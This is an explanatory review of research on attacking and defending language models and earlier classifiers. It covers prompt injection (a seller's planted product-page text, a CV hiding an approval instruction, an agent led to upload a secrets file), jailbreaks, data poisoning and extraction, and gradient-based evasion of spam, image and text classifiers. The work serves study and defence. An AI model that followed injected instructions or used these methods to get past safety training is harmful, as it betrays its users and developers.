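# The main papers on attacking and defending large language models, and what each changed

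## What is being attacked, and the main papers in order

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one, as do assistants that read email, browse the web and write code. An attack on a model is an input, a document or a piece of training data that someone prepares to make the model act against the wishes of its developer or user. Research on these attacks and on defences against them belongs to a field called adversarial machine learning. The field developed around spam filters in the 2000s, moved on to image classifiers in the 2010s and has since shifted towards language models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

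### How developers build a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer gathers text from books, websites, code repositories and archives, cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. In symbols, the network gives a text of T tokens the probability

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

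and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its output, so that real text becomes more probable. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts the quantity at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The product, a base model, continues text and does little else. Web text holds few pairs of an instruction and its answer and a good deal of abuse, as Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, point out, so a base model follows instructions poorly and repeats the abuse.

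The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the same network on example instructions with good responses. This stage uses far less data than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* gives the example of 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion in pretraining, or about one for every 6,700.

Safety training teaches the model to refuse requests that the developer has ruled out. Some of this training uses example requests with a refusal as the correct response. But safety, like politeness or tone, is hard to capture in a single correct reply, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as one reason to collect comparisons instead. A person looks at two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that agrees with those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people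 prefer reply a to reply b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), which is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as a's lead grows. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) also describes direct preference optimization, a shortcut that trains on the comparisons directly, without a reward model.

In practice the stages overlap, and a developer may mix refusals into the instruction data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models at successive stages and found that base models almost never refused, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably but also turned down more harmless requests. Refusal is therefore added late, to a network that has already learned from most of what people write online. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can target this refusal training to recover abilities that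 the developer meant to suppress.

### One stream of tokens

A chat application sends the model a system prompt, the user's message, the conversation so far, and perhaps a document that the software has looked up. In the system prompt, the company running the application says how the model should behave. The software joins all of this text into one sequence and puts markers between the parts. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) prints such a template for Qwen3, an openly available model. One marker opens the user's turn, which contains a text followed by an instruction about that text. A second marker closes the turn, and a third opens the assistant's turn. The markers are tokens like the rest of the sequence.

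The markers are supposed to tell the model which text takes priority: the system prompt comes before the user's messages, and a web page should be treated as information, not as instructions. But the model learns this ranking only in training, and nothing in the software enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can pass a value to a database so that it is never run as a command, but a language model has no such separation between data and commands because it only ever computes a likely next token.

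Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers matter inside the network. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the network's internal activations. Because the words were identical in every case, the classifier could pick up only the effect of the markers. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user markers, so style had more influence than the markers. This was only one conversation, but they saw similar results across several models when they put user-like text inside tool markers.

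This matters more for agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a command line. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes out which tool to use and with what input. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the stream, and the loop repeats until the task is done. Some agents also keep a memory between tasks or exchange messages with other agents. In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a survey of attacks on such systems, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat each of those channels as a possible route for attack. Ye and colleagues tested a small, typical case in which an agent with a command line and a file of secrets on its machine had to summarise a web page, so whoever wrote the page had written part of the agent's input.

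### What attackers want

The oldest aim of an attacker is to make a system give a wrong answer, as when a spammer tries to get an advertisement through a filter as ordinary mail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer, but that a person would still judge correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues produced adversarial examples for deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

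Other attackers want an answer the model is meant to refuse. In an example from Shayegani and colleagues, Alice rewords her prompt until a model that refuses to explain bomb-making explains it. Such an input is called a jailbreak, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) examines why safety training fails to stop it. In work on image attacks, researchers limited how much an attacker could change the picture, because a large change can change the right answer too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, give the example of replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog, which isn't an attack. No similar limit makes sense for jailbreaks, because a harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt was.

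Another kind of attack takes control of someone else's assistant, making the user the victim. In another of the survey's examples, Bob has a shopping assistant in his browser, and Charlie, a seller, plants text on a product page so that the assistant recommends Charlie's goods. In David C's version, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. This is called prompt injection, a name that comes from programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) worked out the indirect form, in which the assistant fetches a page or document containing the attacker's text.

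The remaining target is the training data, which attackers may want to read or add to. Extraction attacks recover training text from a model's outputs, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) did in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. Poisoning attacks place text where a developer will collect it, to change how the finished model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies how much of this text an attacker needs.

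Authors distinguish these aims differently. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a higher-ranking role. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, which excludes injections that merely redirect the assistant's work. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy, or enable misuse, and it lists prompt injection under all four. Two papers can therefore report figures for "jailbreaks" that cover different attacks.

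### What attackers know and can do

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A claim that a system is secure means little without one. In a classic threat model for images, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and wins if the classifier errs. For agents, Mia and colleagues mainly assume an attacker who can write user messages and outside content but cannot touch the system prompt, the weights or the servers.

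White-box attackers have the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads an openly released model. NIST defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and of any defences. With the weights, attackers can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to any part of the input would shift the output, and follow it step by step towards the error they want. Biggio, Corona and colleagues did this to trained classifiers in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013). Assuming white-box access is often unrealistic for a commercial system, but it shows a defender the worst case.

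Black-box attackers can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work assumed the attacker knew the classifier perfectly, and asked how an attacker might learn enough about it to evade it. Attackers can also build an attack on a model they hold and try it on one they do not, which is called transfer. Zou, Wang and colleagues did this with jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge of a model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

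With language models, attackers may also retrain the model. They might do this to remove the refusals from a model that contains dangerous information, and Rando and colleagues list it among the attacks that defenders now have to consider. Retraining an image classifier would only give the attacker a worse classifier on their own computer.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets on which the attack works within a set number of attempts. These two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%, so a defender who reports single attempts and an attacker who reports the best of 100 could report 1% and 63% for the same system.

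Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. This can be easy with agents. Ye and colleagues made 100 attempts on their web-page agent and counted those in which it uploaded the file of secrets to an outside server. Text needs a judge, which can be a person but is more often another language model. Rando and colleagues list several ways model judges go wrong. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. An attack that works on the target model may also work on the judge. And if a defence screens replies with the same judge that later grades it, it will automatically get a perfect score.

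Mia and colleagues add that recent models refuse most plainly harmful requests without any added defence, so a low attack success rate with a new defence should be compared with the rate without it. They also caution that an agent can make an unsafe plan or tool call and still give a harmless final reply, so checking only final replies misses these failures.

### Where the work appeared

The papers come from several research communities. The earliest item below is a talk at an MIT spam conference by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a spam filter. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) reported it to a wider audience. Later that year, KDD, a data-mining conference, published *Adversarial classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004). Work on neural networks, such as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), has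 gone largely to machine-learning conferences like ICLR and ICML. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, published *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* by Jia and Liang (2017) and *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* by Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019). Carlini and colleagues presented their extraction paper at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. Some work also appears at workshops such as the AISec series on AI and security, which are smaller meetings that often run beside a conference.

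Much of the newer work first appeared as preprints, which authors post online themselves. Several concern defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke defences that others had proposed. Three other papers each proposed a defence: *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, by then at OpenAI, and colleagues, 2024), *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) and *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Some important work also appeared on blogs, including Willison's post.

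In the table, "preprint" gives the form in which a work first came out; conferences and workshops later accepted several of these.

| First public | Authors | Title | Outlet | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2004 | Graham-Cumming | How to Beat an Adaptive Spam Filter | MIT Spam Conference (talk) | One learning filter used to defeat another |
| Aug 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues | Adversarial classification | KDD 2004 | Filtering as a game between filter and spammer |
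| Aug 2005 | Lowd and Meek | Adversarial Learning | KDD 2005 | Attackers who must first learn about the filter |
| Sept 2013 | Biggio and colleagues | Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time | ECML PKDD 2013 | Gradient-based evasion of trained classifiers |
| Dec 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Intriguing properties of neural networks | ICLR 2014 | Adversarial examples for deep image networks |
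| Dec 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples | ICLR 2015 | An explanation from linearity, and a fast attack |
| July 2017 | Jia and Liang | Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems | EMNLP 2017 | Distracting sentences added to reading passages |
| Feb 2018 | Athalye and colleagues | Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security | Preprint | Attacks tailored to defences that hide gradients |
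| Aug 2019 | Wallace and colleagues | Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP | EMNLP-IJCNLP 2019 | One trigger phrase for many inputs |
| Dec 2020 | Carlini and colleagues | Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models | USENIX Security 2021 | Recovery of training text from a language model |
| Sept 2022 | Willison | Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3 | Personal blog | The name "prompt injection" |
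| Feb 2023 | Greshake and colleagues | Not What You've Signed Up For | Preprint | Injection through content an assistant retrieves |
| July 2023 | Wei and colleagues | Jailbroken | Preprint | An account of why safety training fails |
| July 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models | Preprint | Automated search for transferable jailbreaks |
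| Apr 2024 | Wallace and colleagues | The Instruction Hierarchy | Preprint | Training models to rank instructions by source |
| Jan 2025 | Sharma and colleagues | Constitutional Classifiers | Preprint | Safety classifiers trained from written rules |
| Mar 2025 | Debenedetti and colleagues | Defeating Prompt Injections by Design | Preprint | An agent design that isolates untrusted data |
| Oct 2025 | Souly and colleagues | Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples | Preprint | Pretraining poisoning compared across model sizes |
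| Oct 2025 | Nasr and colleagues | The Attacker Moves Second | Preprint | Adaptive attacks on many recent language-model defences |
| Mar 2026 | Ye and colleagues | Prompt Injection as Role Confusion | ICML 2026 | Probes for how models represent roles |
| Sept 2026 | Mia and colleagues | Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI | Preprint | Jailbreaks mapped across an agent's components |

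## Adversarial examples in spam filters and image classifiers

Suppose a classifier f gives an input x its correct label y. An adversarial example is an altered version of x, written x′, that f mislabels, so that f(x′) ≠ y, although its correct label is still y. The attacker can make only certain changes, which depend on the task. A spammer can add words as long as the message still advertises the product. Someone hiding malware in a PDF file has to keep the malicious code working. For images, researchers usually let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so that the correct label stays y.

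An ordinary error is a mistake on an input that nobody tampered with, such as a badly written 4 that a classifier reads as a 9. An adversarial example usually starts from an input the classifier gets right, and the attacker chooses the direction of the change instead of adding random noise. Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of change on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but accuracy only fell to 51%.

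### Spam filters, 2004 to 2006

Many early spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that adds up evidence word by word. The filter's score for a message is

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)],

and the filter blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. Each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the other words are. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch alone and add words typical of legitimate mail until the score drops below the threshold.

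John Graham-Cumming gave a talk in January 2004 on finding words that help spam get past a filter. According to a BBC article quoted on Slashdot, he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding random words each time, and trained a second, "evil" filter on the copies that got through. The second filter learned which words helped.

Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a game scored in points. In their simplest version, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost one point per added word, so up to 20 extra words were worth adding. They tested this on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams, and all 481 once the spammer had added the best words. They then built a filter that accounted for such changes. For each incoming message, it calculated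 which spams the spammer would have turned into that message, and counted their probability as evidence of spam. It missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the new one missed 164.

These are good results, but each side knew the other's costs. The spammer also knew the filter's weights, and the filter knew exactly how the spammer would respond. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding game, the two sides never reached a stable outcome. Words that helped the spammer in one round lost their value in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

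Lowd and Meek removed the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Their attacker could only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocked. The attack starts from a legitimate message that gets through and makes it more like the spam, by undoing one difference at a time or replacing two differences with one. It keeps each change if the message still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear filters that check which words are present, the final message differs from the spam by at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker doesn't need to learn the whole filter, which would be much harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

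Lowd and Meek tried the attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 23 changed words and 261,000 test messages to get past a naive Bayes filter. With only 1,000 common words, the medians were 34 changes and 25,000 messages. These medians exclude failed runs, in which the attacker never found a first word that changed a message from blocked to delivered. This happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes. The choice of words also mattered a great deal. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites another 2005 result by Lowd and Meek, that simply adding random or common words did not work against a naive Bayes filter.

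*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) set out a general taxonomy of attacks on learning systems and of possible defences. It separated attacks on the training data from attacks on a finished model, which researchers now usually call poisoning and evasion. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field from this period. They complain that many later papers put its start at 2014, when image researchers took it up, and that those researchers rediscovered several things already known from work on spam and malware.

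### Following the gradient

Naive Bayes is a linear classifier, meaning its score is a weighted sum of the inputs. By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and some hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Šrndić and Laskov found some evidence for this in 2013, when their strongest attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its low success rate was weak evidence that the detector could resist a better attack.

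Biggio and colleagues, with Šrndić and Laskov among them, supplied a better attack later that year. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker looks for the x′ that minimises g(x′) while staying within a distance d_max of the original file x. The method is gradient descent:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current point, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest.
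2. Take a small step in the opposite direction.
3. If the step leaves the permitted region, move back to its edge.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack changes the feature with the largest weight as far as it can, then the one with the next largest. The gradient of a nonlinear classifier changes as the input changes, so the attack recomputes it along the way.

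Biggio and colleagues tested this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers counted about 100 structural keywords in each file. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove them, so the experiment allowed only additions. With the classifiers set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier. Getting past a nonlinear support vector machine took somewhat more additions.

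The attack at first worked much less often on neural networks because the network's score was almost flat for most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards regions with many legitimate files, the attack worked far more often. The networks had seemed robust only because the search had failed. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found the same mistake in published image defences.

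The experiment also tested attackers who couldn't see the classifier. These attackers collected 100 files, had the target label them, trained a substitute on the labels and attacked the substitute. Their files got past the target almost as often as those of attackers with full access. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, although the two models used the same algorithm and differed only in their training data.

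### Changes too small to see

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would give it a new label. They expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

For an image x with m pixel values and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that

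f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1.

The problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for label l, and searched for a suitable weight. They found close adversarial examples for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled altered photographs as ostriches.

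They then tested transfer more thoroughly by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and training a network of the same design on each. They altered test images until the first network got every one wrong. The second network got 5.9% of these images wrong, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they made the alterations about 40% larger on average, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for matching noise.

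The smallest change therefore transferred rather poorly. It moves the image just past the first network's boundary between two labels, and the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place. Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker has no reason to stop there and would keep changing the input until the classifier was confidently wrong. Minimal changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a network is, but they understate what an attacker can do.

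*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes adversarial examples that transfer between different neural networks, between neural networks and other methods such as support vector machines, and even between models for different tasks, such as finding objects and outlining them. It also cites attacks that used transfer against real image-recognition systems. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore weaker protection than it may seem.

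### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers: extremely rare, yet close to every point. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Take a linear model with weights w, and add a change η to its input:

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

If no input may change by more than ε, the score rises most when each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which makes the total change η = ε sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed.

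For example, a classifier might have 10,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.1. If each input changes by 0.01 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, each change adds 0.001 to the score on average, and the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. When the weights are all about the same size, the total is then typically around 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundred times smaller, even though each input changes by the same amount as before. This is why a classifier can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a change too small for people to notice.

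Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. If so, a single gradient should be enough for an attack. Their fast gradient sign method uses

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the training loss, θ the network's weights and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. On a linear model that told 3s from 7s, for which the method is exact, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deep network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read these images without difficulty.

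Goodfellow and colleagues also followed the network's output along the attack direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers, rather than the scattered points expected from the comparison with rational numbers. This would help explain transfer, since an attacker only has to get the direction roughly right, and models trained on the same task learn similar weights. To test this, they took altered digits that a deep network had misread and looked at those a second model also misread. A linear model chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern, did so 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linearity explains a large part of transfer, but not all of it.

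Averaging several networks gave little protection. A group of twelve still misread 91.1% of the digits altered to fool it, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks. The RBF network misread 55.4% of altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions proved hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a trade-off in which the models that are easiest to train are also the easiest to fool.

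### Adversarial training

The fast method made adversarial training practical. In this defence, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this, but their search was too slow to use at scale. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with equal weight on ordinary digits and on digits freshly altered to fool its current version. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered digits barely changed the error rate, which was 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

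Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that later work adopted:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part finds the permitted change δ that gives the largest loss L on an example. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. To approximate the inner maximum, they used projected gradient descent, which takes many small fast gradient sign steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Biggio and colleagues had used the same kind of step and projection against PDF detectors.

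The formula covers only changes of up to ε per pixel, so it gives no assurance about larger changes, rotated images or a sticker over part of the picture. Even within that limit, the protection works only if the search during training finds changes about as harmful as an attacker would find. If the search is weak, the network may learn to resist only the weak attack used in training.

A mathematical guarantee would avoid this last problem. Szegedy and colleagues had already sketched one. They calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. If the product of these figures is small, no small change can have a large effect. AlexNet's eight figures range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, which is far too large to guarantee anything. As Rando and colleagues note, researchers later developed certified defences, which prove that no change within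 a stated limit can alter the answer.

### Fragile but useful features

The linear account is one of several hypotheses about why adversarial examples exist, and Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) open their survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, with a range of them. The best-known rival comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain many faint patterns that help predict the label, but that people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse. A network trained only for accuracy can improve its predictions by using these patterns. An adversarial change then replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another.

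In their main experiment, they took, say, a picture of a dog, altered it slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new network on a whole set of such pictures, whose labels looked wrong to a person. The new network classified ordinary, unaltered pictures far better than chance. The visible content of the training pictures could not have taught it to recognise cats, so it must have learned from the alterations.

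The linear account explains how many small changes add up, but it doesn't predict this result, because it would apply equally well if the weights reflected only accidents of training. The two accounts are compatible, since a network can pick up faint, real patterns and then add them up in a nearly linear way. They differ most in the remedy they imply. On Goodfellow and colleagues' account, a less linear type of model might solve the problem. But if the weakness comes partly from the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, a network that ignores fragile patterns will probably lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

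Both accounts can explain transfer, because models trained on similar data would learn similar weights and similar fragile patterns. The question remains open. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists both accounts and calls transfer poorly understood. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) links transfer to input changes that line up with a model's weights and to the model's complexity.

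### Do real attackers make small changes?

Most of the image research assumed an attacker who may change each pixel only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) objected that they had found few convincing practical situations in which an attacker would have to keep a change invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another picture. Spammers often added whole sentences or paragraphs of unrelated text. A defence against invisible changes might therefore do little against the attacks people actually make.

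The usual reply is that small changes are a necessary first test. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails on small changes will fail against that attacker too. Rando and colleagues defend the limit on the size of changes this way, as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and add that it let researchers compare methods numerically. This seems right, but it only supports conclusions about models that fail the test, since a model that passes may still fail on a cropped picture.

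Biggio and Roli recommend reporting how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, because testing only at one small limit can make a defence look better than it is. In their example, the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, had to recognise 28 kinds of objects. A defence that rejected unusual inputs helped against small changes, but with larger ones the system could not distinguish an altered picture of laundry detergent from a cup, though a person could still clearly see it was detergent.

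In February 2025, more than eleven years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper, Rando and colleagues described even the narrow problem of robustness to small changes as still largely unsolved, and said that many tests of defences lacked rigour. They called the problem a "toy" one because the attacker's aim, the permitted changes and the measure of success are all easy to define.

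## Adversarial text before chatbots

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them slightly and still have an image. Text can't be changed so gradually, so the attacker has to replace whole words or letters, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, a classifier is correct to switch from positive to negative.

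### Searching among real words

A neural language model represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and computes its output from these vectors. The output therefore has a gradient with respect to the vectors, just as an image classifier's output has one with respect to pixels. But Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* that only a finite set of vectors corresponds to real words, so an attacker can't simply take a small step along the gradient. They instead searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the replacement that came closest to moving the vector in the right direction. By changing about 9 words per 71-word film review, they got a classifier to mislabel all 2,000 reviews in its training set. The altered reviews were often not correct English. In one complaint about a film,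 the attack replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent".

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, tested whether inputs found by optimizing over continuous values still work when converted to real words. They searched for inputs that would make a dialogue model trained on technical-support chats give a chosen reply. When they could set the input vectors freely, they succeeded for 95% of 500 ordinary replies. They also tried representing each input word as a list of weights over the whole vocabulary, with a penalty that pushed the weights towards a single word. This worked for 63.4% of the replies, but for none once they replaced each list with its highest-weighted word. He and Glass concluded that the search has to stay among real words at every step.

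### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang avoided the problem of preserving meaning by leaving the original text alone and adding a sentence to it. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, in which the answer is always a stretch of the paragraph. Their main attack has four steps:

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
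2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay people to correct the grammar and to throw out any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

The attack then adds each surviving version (at most five) to the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

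Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions and scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. The full attack, which keeps the worst of up to five attempts, cut the systems' average score from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. Adding one approved sentence at random, without consulting the system, still cut it to about 47. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentence and to 79.5 under the full attack, though the larger drop partly reflects ordinary slips, which keeping the worst attempt picks up. In four systems that Jia and Liang studied closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

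Another version searched for any ten words that would confuse the system, grammatical or not. It lowered the four systems' average score to 6.7. This attack needed the system's probabilities and sometimes thousands of queries per question, and its word strings transferred less well to other systems. Strings built for one system reduced that system's score to 7.6 but left the other three between 54 and 61.

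Jia and Liang found that the reading systems barely distinguished a sentence that answered the question from one that merely shared most of its words. They called this fault overstability. Image classifiers have the opposite fault, reacting too strongly to meaningless changes. Retraining one reading system on these misleading sentences raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph, the retrained system scored only 39.2, against 34.3 without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

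### Estimating the effect of a swap

Trying every possible replacement is slow. A 20-word sentence and a 10,000-word vocabulary allow about 200,000 single swaps, each of which would need its own run of the model. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, which the language-processing conference ACL published in 2018, showed how to estimate the effect of all of them from a single gradient computation. For word vectors, the estimate is

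change in loss ≈ (v_new − v_old) · g,

where v_old is the vector of the current word, v_new that of its replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's vector. A higher loss means a worse answer.

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, the current word is (1, 0), the gradient is (0.5, 2), and the candidates are (0, 1) and (2, 1).

- For (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), and the estimate is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 1.5.
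- For (2, 1), the difference is (1, 1), and the estimate is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.5.

The attacker tries the second candidate first. The formula treats the loss as linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues' fast method does for images. The estimate can be very inaccurate because a swap moves the input much further than a faint change to a pixel does. Later attacks use the estimate to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one to find its actual loss.

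Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads letters instead of whole words. Changing one letter in "mood" made the classifier switch its label for a report about a township's centenary from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). By changing up to 10% of an article's characters, their search found a version that the classifier got wrong with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of articles. The typos had little effect on people, whose median accuracy at sorting the articles fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

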